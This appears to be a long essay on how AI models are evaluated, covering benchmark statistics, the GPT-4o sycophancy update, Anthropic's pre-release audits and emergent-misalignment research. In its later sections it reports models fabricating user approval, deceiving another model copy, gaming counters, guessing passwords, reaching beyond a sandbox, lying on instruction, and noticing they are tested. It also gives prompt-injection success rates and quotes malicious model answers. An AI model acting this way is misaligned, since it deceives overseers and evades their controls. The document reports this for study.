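Full reporting doesn't show which of the 12 results are real. To find out, the laboratory needs held-out data, which it sets aside while looking for effects and then uses only to check them. Suppose the retraining changed what 10 of the 200 tests measure, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting such a change. The first round finds 8 real effects and about 9.5 false ones, so more than half of the findings are false. The laboratory then repeats only the tests that showed an effect, on new questions and again at the 5% level. On average, 6.4 real effects and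 0.5 false ones survive, so only about 7% of the remaining findings are false, but the two rounds together miss 3.6 of the 10 real effects.

The new questions also give a fairer estimate of each effect's size, because the effects that stood out in the first round did so partly by luck. But this works only if the researchers don't use those questions until they have chosen what to check. If they look at the results, adjust the hypothesis and test it on the same questions, those questions no longer provide an independent check.

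Held-out questions don't remove confounders. If an AI judge gives long answers higher scores, it will do the same on held-out questions. Held-out questions also can't show that the training method caused the change, because another copy of the model might turn out differently after the same training. The laboratory would have to repeat the training to find out.

### Forty tests of the same ability

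A second objection to large collections of tests is that most of them measure much the same thing. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910, gives the reliability of an average of k tests when every pair correlates at r:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the tests share one factor and reflect it equally, r is the factor's share of the variation in each test. Averaging k tests leaves the variation from the factor unchanged and divides the remaining variation by k, so R is the factor's share of the variation in the average.

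With r at 0.8, four tests give 3.2 / 3.4, or 0.94, and forty give 32 / 32.2, or 0.99. The extra 36 tests add very little to a measurement of the shared ability. They also don't help much with finding something new if they all respond to that ability. Averaging them can hide a change that one of them detects. If a model falls 20 points on one test and stays the same on the other 39, its average drops by half a point.

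Real benchmarks overlap slightly less than this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across categories. Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates raises these figures, because models from years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

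### How much one factor explains

Principal component analysis is a common way to summarise the overlap. It finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then finds further sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models on benchmarks that included knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three explained about 97%. Using these few components and only models weaker than GPT-3.5, the researchers accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler benchmarks.

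In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found a first component that explained 78.3% of the variance for base models and 70.8% for chat models. They used this component to check whether safety benchmarks measured anything besides general capability, and many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with it. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a conversation test they classed as an alignment benchmark. A company could therefore raise its score on some safety benchmarks just by building a more capable model.

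Later work has mostly found a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) covers newer benchmarks, including tests of agents and vision. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, analysed a public leaderboard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis instead of principal components. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also examined how the overlap changed over time.

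| Analysis | Data | Variation explained by the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models | Nearly 80% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models, 12 benchmarks | 70.8% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 models, 6 benchmarks | 75.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
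| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

The range is wide partly because the analyses cover different models and tests. Krakauer's models run from weak systems of 2023 to much stronger ones, which tends to make every score rise together. When he analysed four benchmarks separately by period, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, which are far too few to establish a trend.

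Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the overlap. One deep ability may improve everything, or developers may work separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. The second component in Epoch's data slightly supports the latter, though it is only borderline significant. Models score high on this component if they are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five are all versions of Claude, whose developer has concentrated on agentic coding.

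### Rare differences that a summary hides

Sha and Zhao also calculate how many independent tests a collection is worth, which they call its effective dimensionality. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variation that the components explain, it is

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The effective dimensionality, d, ranges from 1, when one component explains everything, to the number of tests, when all the components explain equal amounts. Forty tests that all correlate at 0.8 have an effective dimensionality of 1.54, only slightly more than the 1.37 for four tests with the same correlation. Sha and Zhao got 1.7 for the six-benchmark leaderboard. Two of its benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, correlated at 0.96, so an average of the six counts nearly the same result twice.

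Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, found that the figure depends heavily on which models are compared. For 12 benchmarks, it was 2.1 across 295 models but 4.8 among the better half. For a more varied set of 31 benchmarks, it was 7.1 across 49 leading models. Benchmarks that separate weak models from strong ones in similar ways can still rank the strongest models differently. When Wang repeatedly split the 12 benchmarks at random into two groups of six, the two groups ranked different models first in 92% of the splits.

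Effective dimensionality is also a poor guide to whether a test is worth keeping. Adding one uncorrelated test to 39 that correlate with each other at 0.8 raises it only from 1.54 to 1.62, yet the added test might be the only one that detects deception.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports a case where a single ability score hid a real decline. Amber-6.7B got worse on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, during its first stage of training, but its ability score, estimated from all the benchmarks together, went up. Overlap between tests across many models is a good reason not to run forty similar ones, but it is only weak evidence that training will move all the scores in the same direction.

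### What a broad evaluation costs

Agent benchmarks are expensive because a single task can take many steps, while tests with short written answers are usually much cheaper. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues reported in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) that 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000. That is about $1.84 per run, or just under $500 for each model on each benchmark. At that price, testing one model before and after an intervention would cost about $9,000 on nine benchmarks and nearly $200,000 on 200. Running tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines cut the time from weeks to hours.

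Researchers can reduce the cost of testing by running a few tests and predicting the results of the rest. Wang found that 7 of the 12 benchmarks were enough to cover 90% of the variation in the full set. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tested MatrixFormer, a program that predicts a model's missing scores from its known scores and those of other models.

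This works best when a model resembles the others. In one batch of the MatrixFormer tests, one model scored 15 standard deviations above the mean on a task. That mean came from only two other scores, so the figure may exaggerate how unusual the model was. Still, a simpler prediction method had a typical error of 1.41 on that batch, compared with 0.72 for MatrixFormer. A laboratory looking for unexpected effects wants to find departures like this, so it can't safely replace all the missing tests with predictions.

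### Platt and the experiment that rules something out

John Platt, a biophysicist, made the classic case for focused experiments in "Strong Inference", published in *Science* in 1964. He argued that fields such as molecular biology advanced so much faster than others because their researchers routinely listed several possible explanations, designed an experiment that would rule out at least one, ran it carefully, and repeated the process with whatever remained. Listing several explanations also made researchers less attached to any one of them.

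Yes-or-no experiments can narrow down many possibilities quickly when each one builds on the last. If each experiment rules out half the remaining possibilities, twenty are enough to single out one from about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Platt criticized measurements that ruled nothing out, writing that scientists describe them as bricks for the temple of science but most just lie around the brickyard.

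This is a good answer to Wentworth's complaint about one-bit experiments. The CoinRun wall test was the kind of experiment Platt recommends, and 200 unrelated tests would not have settled the question any faster.

However, Platt's method works only if the true explanation is on the list. A company that listed only "better answers" and "no effect" for its retrained chatbot would never have tested whether the AI judge preferred longer answers. Platt's evidence was also selective, since he drew his lesson from unusually successful fields.

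A researcher who writes down a hypothesis and names one comparison to test it before seeing the data can't choose the most flattering of 200 comparisons afterwards, and doesn't need to correct for the other 199. *Principles of scientific research conduct, peer review, and publication*, which gives a journal editor's view, considers hypothesis-driven research the best way to answer a specific question. But it warns that investigators may notice something unexpected and not pursue it because it lies outside their hypothesis. A laboratory can avoid much of this problem by naming one main comparison in advance and reporting everything else as exploratory.

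### What a single benchmark does well

Hardt defends benchmarks as a way of choosing between models, because researchers can see that one method performs better than another without agreeing on why it works.

One of Hardt's examples in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* is CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. More than 15,000 papers have used it. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on the much larger ImageNet, even though CIFAR-10 looks far too limited to guide a whole field. Developers could therefore try out designs on CIFAR-10 with little compute and scale up the promising ones. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers put test sets on the internet when, according to statistical theory, they should have locked them away, and the field advanced anyway.

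Language models make this harder because developers have trained them on different and often unknown data. Hardt proposes training every model on the same examples of the task before testing it, so that none is better prepared. This gives a fairer comparison of what the models can learn to do, but it no longer measures them in the form people use.

Adding more tasks doesn't necessarily make a ranking more trustworthy. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They apply Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting systems, to benchmarks that combine each task's ranking of the models.

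Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place on five tasks. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two, so A leads. Then someone adds model C, which comes last on the three tasks that A wins and second on the two that B wins. A's average place is now 1.8 and B's is 1.6, so B leads, although neither model has changed. Zhang and Hardt found that the more diverse a benchmark's tasks are, the more sensitive its ranking is to trivial changes.

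This is a strong argument against combining varied tests into one ranking. It is a much weaker argument against running them, because a researcher who compares a model before and after an intervention can report the five results separately. A stable ranking only helps someone choose between models, and it won't reveal that both have started to mislead their users.

### The gorilla in the data

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, argue that having a hypothesis can stop researchers from noticing other things. They gave students invented data on the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took on one day, with separate files for men and women. One group had to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women took different numbers of steps on average, and say what else they could conclude. The other group only had to say what they concluded from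 the data.

A plot of steps against body mass index showed a picture of a gorilla waving. Students could test the three hypotheses without plotting the data, and many who had those hypotheses never plotted it.

Yanai and Lercher report that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to find the gorilla (odds ratio 4.8, p = 0.034, 33 students). An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a blog post by the statisticians Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau, gives the counts. Nine of the 14 students without a hypothesis (64%) found the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 19 with one (26%), so the first group was about 2.4 times as likely to find it.

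Wagenmakers and Gronau consider the evidence modest. By their calculation, the results are about six times as likely if having hypotheses makes students miss the gorilla as if it makes no difference. Someone who was 50% confident in the effect beforehand would now be about 86% confident. The cause is also uncertain, because the students with hypotheses had more work. They may have skipped plotting the data to save time, not because the hypotheses narrowed their attention. A third group with unrelated exercises of the same length would help separate these explanations.

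Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, object to the idea of exploring data without a hypothesis. They argue that researchers always have some expectation about what matters, and that even statistical tools have assumptions built into them. They cite gravitational waves, which physicists found only because they had a theory from which they could work out what to look for and what kind of detector to build.

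Felin and colleagues also think the gorilla is a poor stand-in for a discovery, because a new scientific fact, unlike a gorilla, may mean nothing to someone without the right theory. In another experiment, 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules missed a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. Felin and colleagues expect that the radiologists would have found it if asked to look for anything unusual.

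In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher (2021) reply that researchers do need background knowledge, but that Felin and colleagues have stretched the word "hypothesis" to cover any expectation. Yanai and Lercher use it for an idea that someone sets out to test. They explain that the gorilla was just a way to record whether students had plotted the data, and that plotting can also reveal clusters and outliers that matter to scientists. They agree that any idea that comes from exploration then needs a rigorous test.

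The critique's best example involves Denis Noble, who co-wrote it. Some of his colleagues had measured an electrical current in the heart that they had not set out to test for. It switched on in an unexpected way, and the laboratory called it the "funny" current. Later work showed that it came from a different kind of channel than they had thought, and Noble and Dario DiFrancesco spent five years rebuilding the mathematical theory of heart rhythm.

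The funny current partly supports both sides. No hypothesis predicted it, but the researchers recognized it as odd only because they knew what normal heart currents looked like. Someone examining a retrained language model needs a similar baseline, such as a good record of its earlier behavior.

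## What batteries planned in advance cover and miss

Researchers can build a baseline by running the same battery of tests on every version of a model. If a score changes from one version to the next, they have a reason to look closer. But a battery only shows changes in the things its designers chose to measure, so how they choose matters a lot.

### A grid of uses and qualities

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), released in 2022 by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, was an early attempt to choose tests systematically. Bommasani, Liang and Lee, in *Language Models are Changing AI*, explain that the team first mapped the possible uses of a language model and then selected tests from that map. The team called each use a scenario, which consists of a task, a language and a domain (the genre of the text, who wrote it and when). Summarising recent news articles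 in English would be one scenario. The team picked 16 core scenarios, favouring uses that matter to society, different varieties of English, and tests it could afford to run.

The team also listed the qualities people want from a model whatever they use it for, and measured seven of them:

- accuracy
- calibration, or whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right
- robustness, for example to typos
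- fairness, for example to speakers of different dialects
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

Sixteen scenarios and seven qualities make a grid of 112 cells. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reports that the team could fill 98 of them, or 87.5%.

Earlier collections usually gave each task one main score, most often accuracy, and tested toxicity separately. In the grid, accuracy mostly rose and fell with robustness and fairness, but in some scenarios certain models did much worse when the text contained typos or was written in another dialect, a drop that accuracy alone would not show.

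HELM also made models easier to compare. Before HELM, developers chose their own tests, and the original papers on Google's T5 and a similarly prominent Anthropic model had no dataset in common. Earlier work had tested each model on an average of 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios. The HELM team raised that to 96% for 30 models, using the same prompting method for all of them.

Finally, the team listed what the first version left out, so that readers could tell an untested quality from one that had passed. That version covered only English, left out newer uses such as copywriting, and did not measure how people and models interact.

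Stanford has since moved from the original grid to smaller, more specialised leaderboards. HELM Safety (2024) combines five safety benchmarks, including BBQ and HarmBench, and HELM Capabilities (2025) uses one benchmark for each of five abilities. These leaderboards are easier to keep current, but they don't measure every quality in every use. The companies that build the models now do the broadest testing, and they publish much of it in documents called system cards.

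### Tests that a model writes

A team of 50 people spent a year on HELM. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tried to cover many behaviours with less human work. They described a behaviour to a language model, had it write many test questions, and used a model to filter out the poor ones. This produced 154 datasets. Human raters agreed with 90 to 100% of the model's labels for which answers showed the behaviour.

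Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's own opinion back to them. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. They also found that training on human feedback could make a model express a stronger wish to avoid being shut down.

Many of these tests ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, so they are open to Wentworth's objection that what a model says about shutdown is not the same as what it does during one. The sycophancy test is more direct, because agreeing with the user is the behaviour it measures. Automation made each new test easy to create, but people still had to decide which behaviours to test and use the tests when the results mattered.

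### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had gone through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
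|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |

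OpenAI's staff testers, who know its rules for model behaviour well, did not specifically report sycophancy. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

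OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes in the update had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial when tested alone. The changes made new use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The A/B test was a poor cross-check because it counted the same user ratings that the model was trained on. Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. A model trained on those ratings may learn to agree more, and it will then score well in the test even if its answers have not improved.

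OpenAI had a large battery of tests, but its release checks did not include one for sycophancy. Adding a hundred mathematics tests would not have made this failure easier to see. Perez and colleagues had published a test for sycophancy more than two years earlier, OpenAI's own rules discouraged the behavior, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not reached the release process.

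The company did have a warning, because its measures disagreed. Users liked the model and some experts didn't, which could mean the model had become more pleasing without becoming better. OpenAI could have tested that explanation quickly by giving the old and new versions the same bad plans and counting how often each praised them. Instead, it weighed the two results against each other and went with the users.

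It is easy to overrate the testers in hindsight, since experienced people may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious hidden fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 70% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 28%:

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.28

With those invented figures, most uneasy feelings would be false alarms, but a 28% chance of a real problem would still justify a few days of targeted testing before millions of people received the update.

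OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain models early, and publish known limitations with smaller updates.

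### What Anthropic checks before a release

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how large a developer's battery has become. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. The card covers capabilities, cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, harmful requests, attacks on agents, alignment and the model's possible welfare. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview.

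Anthropic released version 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes section headings from that version's system card, and they show a similar structure, with parts on training, pilot use and an automated audit.

Besides scores, Anthropic has evidence from staff who use its models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview lists their casual reports separately from automated monitoring. Staff can report anything they notice, but nobody knows how many odd events went unreported.

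Automated monitoring is more systematic. For version 5.1, Anthropic used software to examine records of the model's use inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model got around a restriction to finish a task. In one case, it needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, so it made up a quotation from the user. In another, a second copy of the model refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user. The first copy then started a third and falsely told it that the user had written the review and wanted it posted. A safeguard blocked the command.

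The monitoring also found behaviour that few people would think to test for. When asked to count alerts that had received no human response, the model invented a user who congratulated it, and then reset the counter. A rate below 0.01% still allows up to 100 cases in every million outputs. The monitoring software can also miss cases, so the true rate may be higher.

Reviewing a model's training can show where a behaviour comes from. Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, people at Anthropic read records from exercises in which the model operated a computer through its screen. Some exercises began at a login page but gave the model no password. The model earned rewards for guessing common passwords such as "admin123", and in more extreme cases for creating new access keys.

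Anthropic then built a test with a login page in environments that did not have this fault. Every Claude model it tried guessed at credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 went further in about 20% of runs. In a wider check, Anthropic found that around half of the computer-use exercises either rewarded cheating or made it possible, and it removed those exercises from future training.

Its earlier quality checks had missed this partly because they used older models, which weren't capable enough to find some of the loopholes. A before-and-after comparison of versions would have missed it too, because all the models guessed passwords 100% of the time and the test would have shown no change.

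### One session of the automated audit

The broadest part of Anthropic's battery is an automated behavioural audit, in which one model interviews another and a judge model scores the result. For each model tested, Anthropic runs about 4,100 sessions based on roughly 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by people. The metrics in the September card add up to 60 scored dimensions.

A session starts with a short description of a scenario. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user has come to depend heavily on the chatbot for emotional support. An investigator model, which was Claude Mythos 5 or a less inhibited version of it, turns the description into a conversation. It can write the tested model's instructions, play the user, and invent tools and their results. In some sessions it can connect the tested model to a real, isolated computer. It can also rewind and try another approach, so one session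 may contain dozens of conversations.

The tested model sees only the conversation it is in. In this case, an early version of Mythos 5.1 talked with the user over many simulated months. It declined to make major life decisions for them and kept directing them to a therapist and people in their life.

The judge, also Claude Mythos 5, then reads the record. It scores the session on two obvious dimensions for this scenario, sycophancy and whether the model encouraged a delusion, but also on help with weapons, political propaganda, invented inputs and dozens of others. It skips a dimension only when the set-up makes it impossible to apply. Anthropic averages the scores across all sessions and compares the averages with those of earlier models.

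Scoring every behavior in every scenario can reveal unwanted behavior in a scenario written for a different purpose, such as a political slant in a conversation about personal finance. But the average scores depend on the mix of scenarios, so Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models.

### What the averages leave out

An average over 4,100 sessions can hide a severe problem that occurs in only a few. If a new version scores seven points worse on one dimension in 20 sessions, its average changes by only 0.03 points on a scale that goes up to 10. Somebody would have to look at the highest individual scores to find the problem. Anthropic's experts read hundreds of transcripts, chosen in several ways, as part of the wider alignment assessment.

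Testing 60 dimensions at the 5% level would also produce about three false alarms by chance. Because the dimensions overlap, the false alarms could cluster and look like a pattern.

Rare behaviour is harder to catch. When an event never occurs in n independent sessions, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n. With 4,100 sessions, that is 0.07%, or roughly one in 1,400. This limit applies only to the kind of situation the audit creates, because the sessions are not a random sample of real use. A behaviour that depends on one particular scenario has about two chances to appear.

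Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. The model's review criticised the draft for omitting some gaps from its list of blind spots, including thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of sessions could characterise behaviour that rare.

The published list does include very long tasks, groups of agents working together, languages other than English, and tasks that a model can complete only by breaking out of its test environment. Models may also recognize that the simulated settings aren't real. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema cites the Mythos 5.2 card, which reports that 43% of the model's audit transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

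The investigator, the tested model and the judge come from the same family, so they may all miss the same fault, and the audit couldn't reveal it. Anthropic tests for favouritism by having a model grade bad transcripts and telling it that either Claude or another company's model wrote them. Mythos 5.1 was only 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when told that Claude wrote them. But the test changes only the name on the transcript, so it wouldn't detect a fault that every Claude model fails to recognise.

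Other measurements in the battery can contradict the audit, as happened with honesty. In the audit, Mythos 5.1 seemed somewhat more honest than earlier models and less likely to falsely claim to have finished a task. But on MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else, Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate than every Claude model since Mythos Preview.

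The model's written reasoning helps explain the difference. A MASK prompt might include an instruction to assert that the moon landing was fake. Mythos 5.1 recognised the claim as false but went along because it considered the harm low. It apparently deceives less on its own initiative and more when told to. A single honesty score would have averaged the two behaviours, but a company that wants to use the model as a spokesperson needs to know how it behaves when told to deceive.

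### A surprise from outside and an inconclusive result

Despite all this testing, it was an outside partner that made one of the more worrying discoveries about Fable 5.1. The partner ran the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what it can reach, but let it send code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model wrote code that made the compiler fetch files the model should not have been able to see. The partner then searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing.

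Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity. The model didn't hide what it had done, altered nothing outside the test and seemed to be trying to finish its task. The company concluded that models without clear boundaries will use their tools in "expansive and sometimes surprising ways". It has since added measures of sandbox escape to its audit.

Fable 5 had already shown the behaviour in the older record, but nobody noticed until the partner saw a second case and knew what to search for. That search would have been impossible if the battery had stored only scores.

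Some planned tests run without trouble but still don't answer the question. Anthropic tests whether a model could run a political influence campaign by itself, using a version with less training against harmful behaviour. The model runs a campaign to suppress voting or stir up domestic division, and can score up to 32 points. The figures below are medians of eight attempts at the hardest level.

| Model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
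|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of risk for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive. The score was close to the maximum, so the test could no longer separate models near the threshold. Claude also simulated the targets of the manipulation campaign, while the tier's definition depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and keep their changed beliefs.

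These are fair objections, and the second is a standard problem of construct validity. But simulated targets were just as unrealistic when earlier models scored lower, so if a high score can't show that the model has crossed the threshold, a low one shouldn't be very reassuring either. Anthropic is developing a more realistic test.

Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that Anthropic gathers a lot of data from its biological tests of Mythos 5.2, then decides by feel whether the model has reached the next level of risk. He says Anthropic should state what result would have triggered that level. He thinks the company mostly decides well, but a threshold set in advance would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome score.

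### Training toward the tests

Once a developer knows which tests a model has to pass, the tests influence the model, even if no one cheats. Suppose a company trains 20 versions that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 80%, and releases the one with the best score. If each score has an independent standard error of 1.8 points, the released version will average a little over 83% on the test but about 80% on new questions.

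Training directly on the battery does more damage, because it can raise a score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. Suppose a developer writes 200 conversations in which a user proposes a terrible business plan, and finds that the model praises 40% of the plans. The developer trains the model on 120 of the conversations and holds out the other 80. Afterwards, the model praises 2% of the plans it trained on and 30% of the held-out plans. The standard error of the 30% is about five points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. The model has learned the particular conversations and improved much less in general.

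If the model had also praised only 2% of the held-out plans, the result would have been better, but the model might still have learned to criticise business plans while continuing to praise bad poems. The developer would need a different kind of test to find out, because more business plans wouldn't reveal how the model treats poems.

Anthropic tries to keep its alignment tests separate from its training in more than the questions they use. Unless it says otherwise, the tests don't share tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs with the training, and many cover behaviour that the training doesn't target directly. This separation helped in the password test, which used environments without the original fault and so could show that the guessing had spread beyond the exercises that rewarded it.

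Fixed tests can become misleading even if nobody trains on them. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will obey it. The security company Gray Swan built an automated attacker for 40 coding scenarios, and later a stronger one trained for longer on more varied attacks. Each had 200 attempts per scenario. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models that could reason before answering and had no special protection against such attacks.

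| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker and much less safe against the stronger one. These are worst-case figures, because Gray Swan trained both attackers on the test's scenarios and a real attacker would rarely get 200 tries. But a developer that used only the earlier test could have kept reporting low attack success rates for Opus 5.

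The row for Fable 5.1 also has a confounder. When a safety filter detects a possible cybersecurity request, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the earlier test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests it handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall rate of 9.26% is a reasonable estimate for the product, which includes the filter, but we can learn almost nothing from it about Fable 5.1. The zero rate on Fable 5.1's own answers is also hard to interpret, because the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like an attack.

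Keeping a test out of training gets harder once the test has revealed a fault, because the developer will want to train the fault away. Anthropic, for example, has added training exercises meant to discourage the cheating it found in computer use. If those exercises closely resemble the test that revealed the cheating, a better score next time could mean that the model cheats less or that it has learned to recognize the test. The developer then needs a new test, preferably written by people who haven't seen the exercises.

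## Searching model outputs for behaviour no one listed

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, reported that models they had trained to write insecure code had started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When the researchers asked one model for three philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. When they posed as someone who'd had enough of their husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. They named the effect emergent misalignment. Nobody had written a test for it, and Betley called it "a totally accidental finding".

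### A model that rated itself 40 out of 100

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how the group came across the effect while studying how much models can report about themselves. They had trained GPT-4o on choices such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50, and the model then described itself as "risk-seeking", although words like "risk" never appeared in the training data.

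They tried the same thing with 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, and rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100. The researchers then asked it to rate its alignment, meaning how well its goals fit human values, and its rating was 40.

That figure was weak evidence, since a model that has learned to rate its code badly might rate everything about itself badly. But it made the researchers curious. As an obvious first check, they asked the model for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. It gave malicious answers only when they moved on to harmless questions, such as what to do when bored.

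A safety test made up of harmful requests might therefore have missed the problem. The researchers also compared their code-trained model with jailbroken models, which were trained to stop refusing harmful requests. On innocuous questions such as "What's your wish?", the code-trained model gave malicious answers much more often than the jailbroken ones. Willingness to help with harmful requests is evidently a different property from malice in ordinary conversation, so a test for one is a poor way to predict the other.

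The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect less often, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the researchers asked for code.

Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. The researchers trained one model on secure code and another on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that neither model showed the same effect, so training on code was not enough to cause it, even when the code was insecure. It seemed to matter that the assistant gave flawed code to someone who hadn't asked for it. Platt recommended this kind of focused experiment.

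*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that training on secure code, not just insecure code, makes models somewhat less aligned, so it measures emergent misalignment as the difference in misalignment between models trained on insecure code and those trained on secure code. In response to one prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but recommended tracking the friend down with a gun after training on insecure code.

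### What later experiments found

Insecure code turned out to be a fairly mild trigger. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports, and got malicious answers 40% of the time. Training data written by people rather than an AI can also cause broad misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found this with answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, and the answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment.

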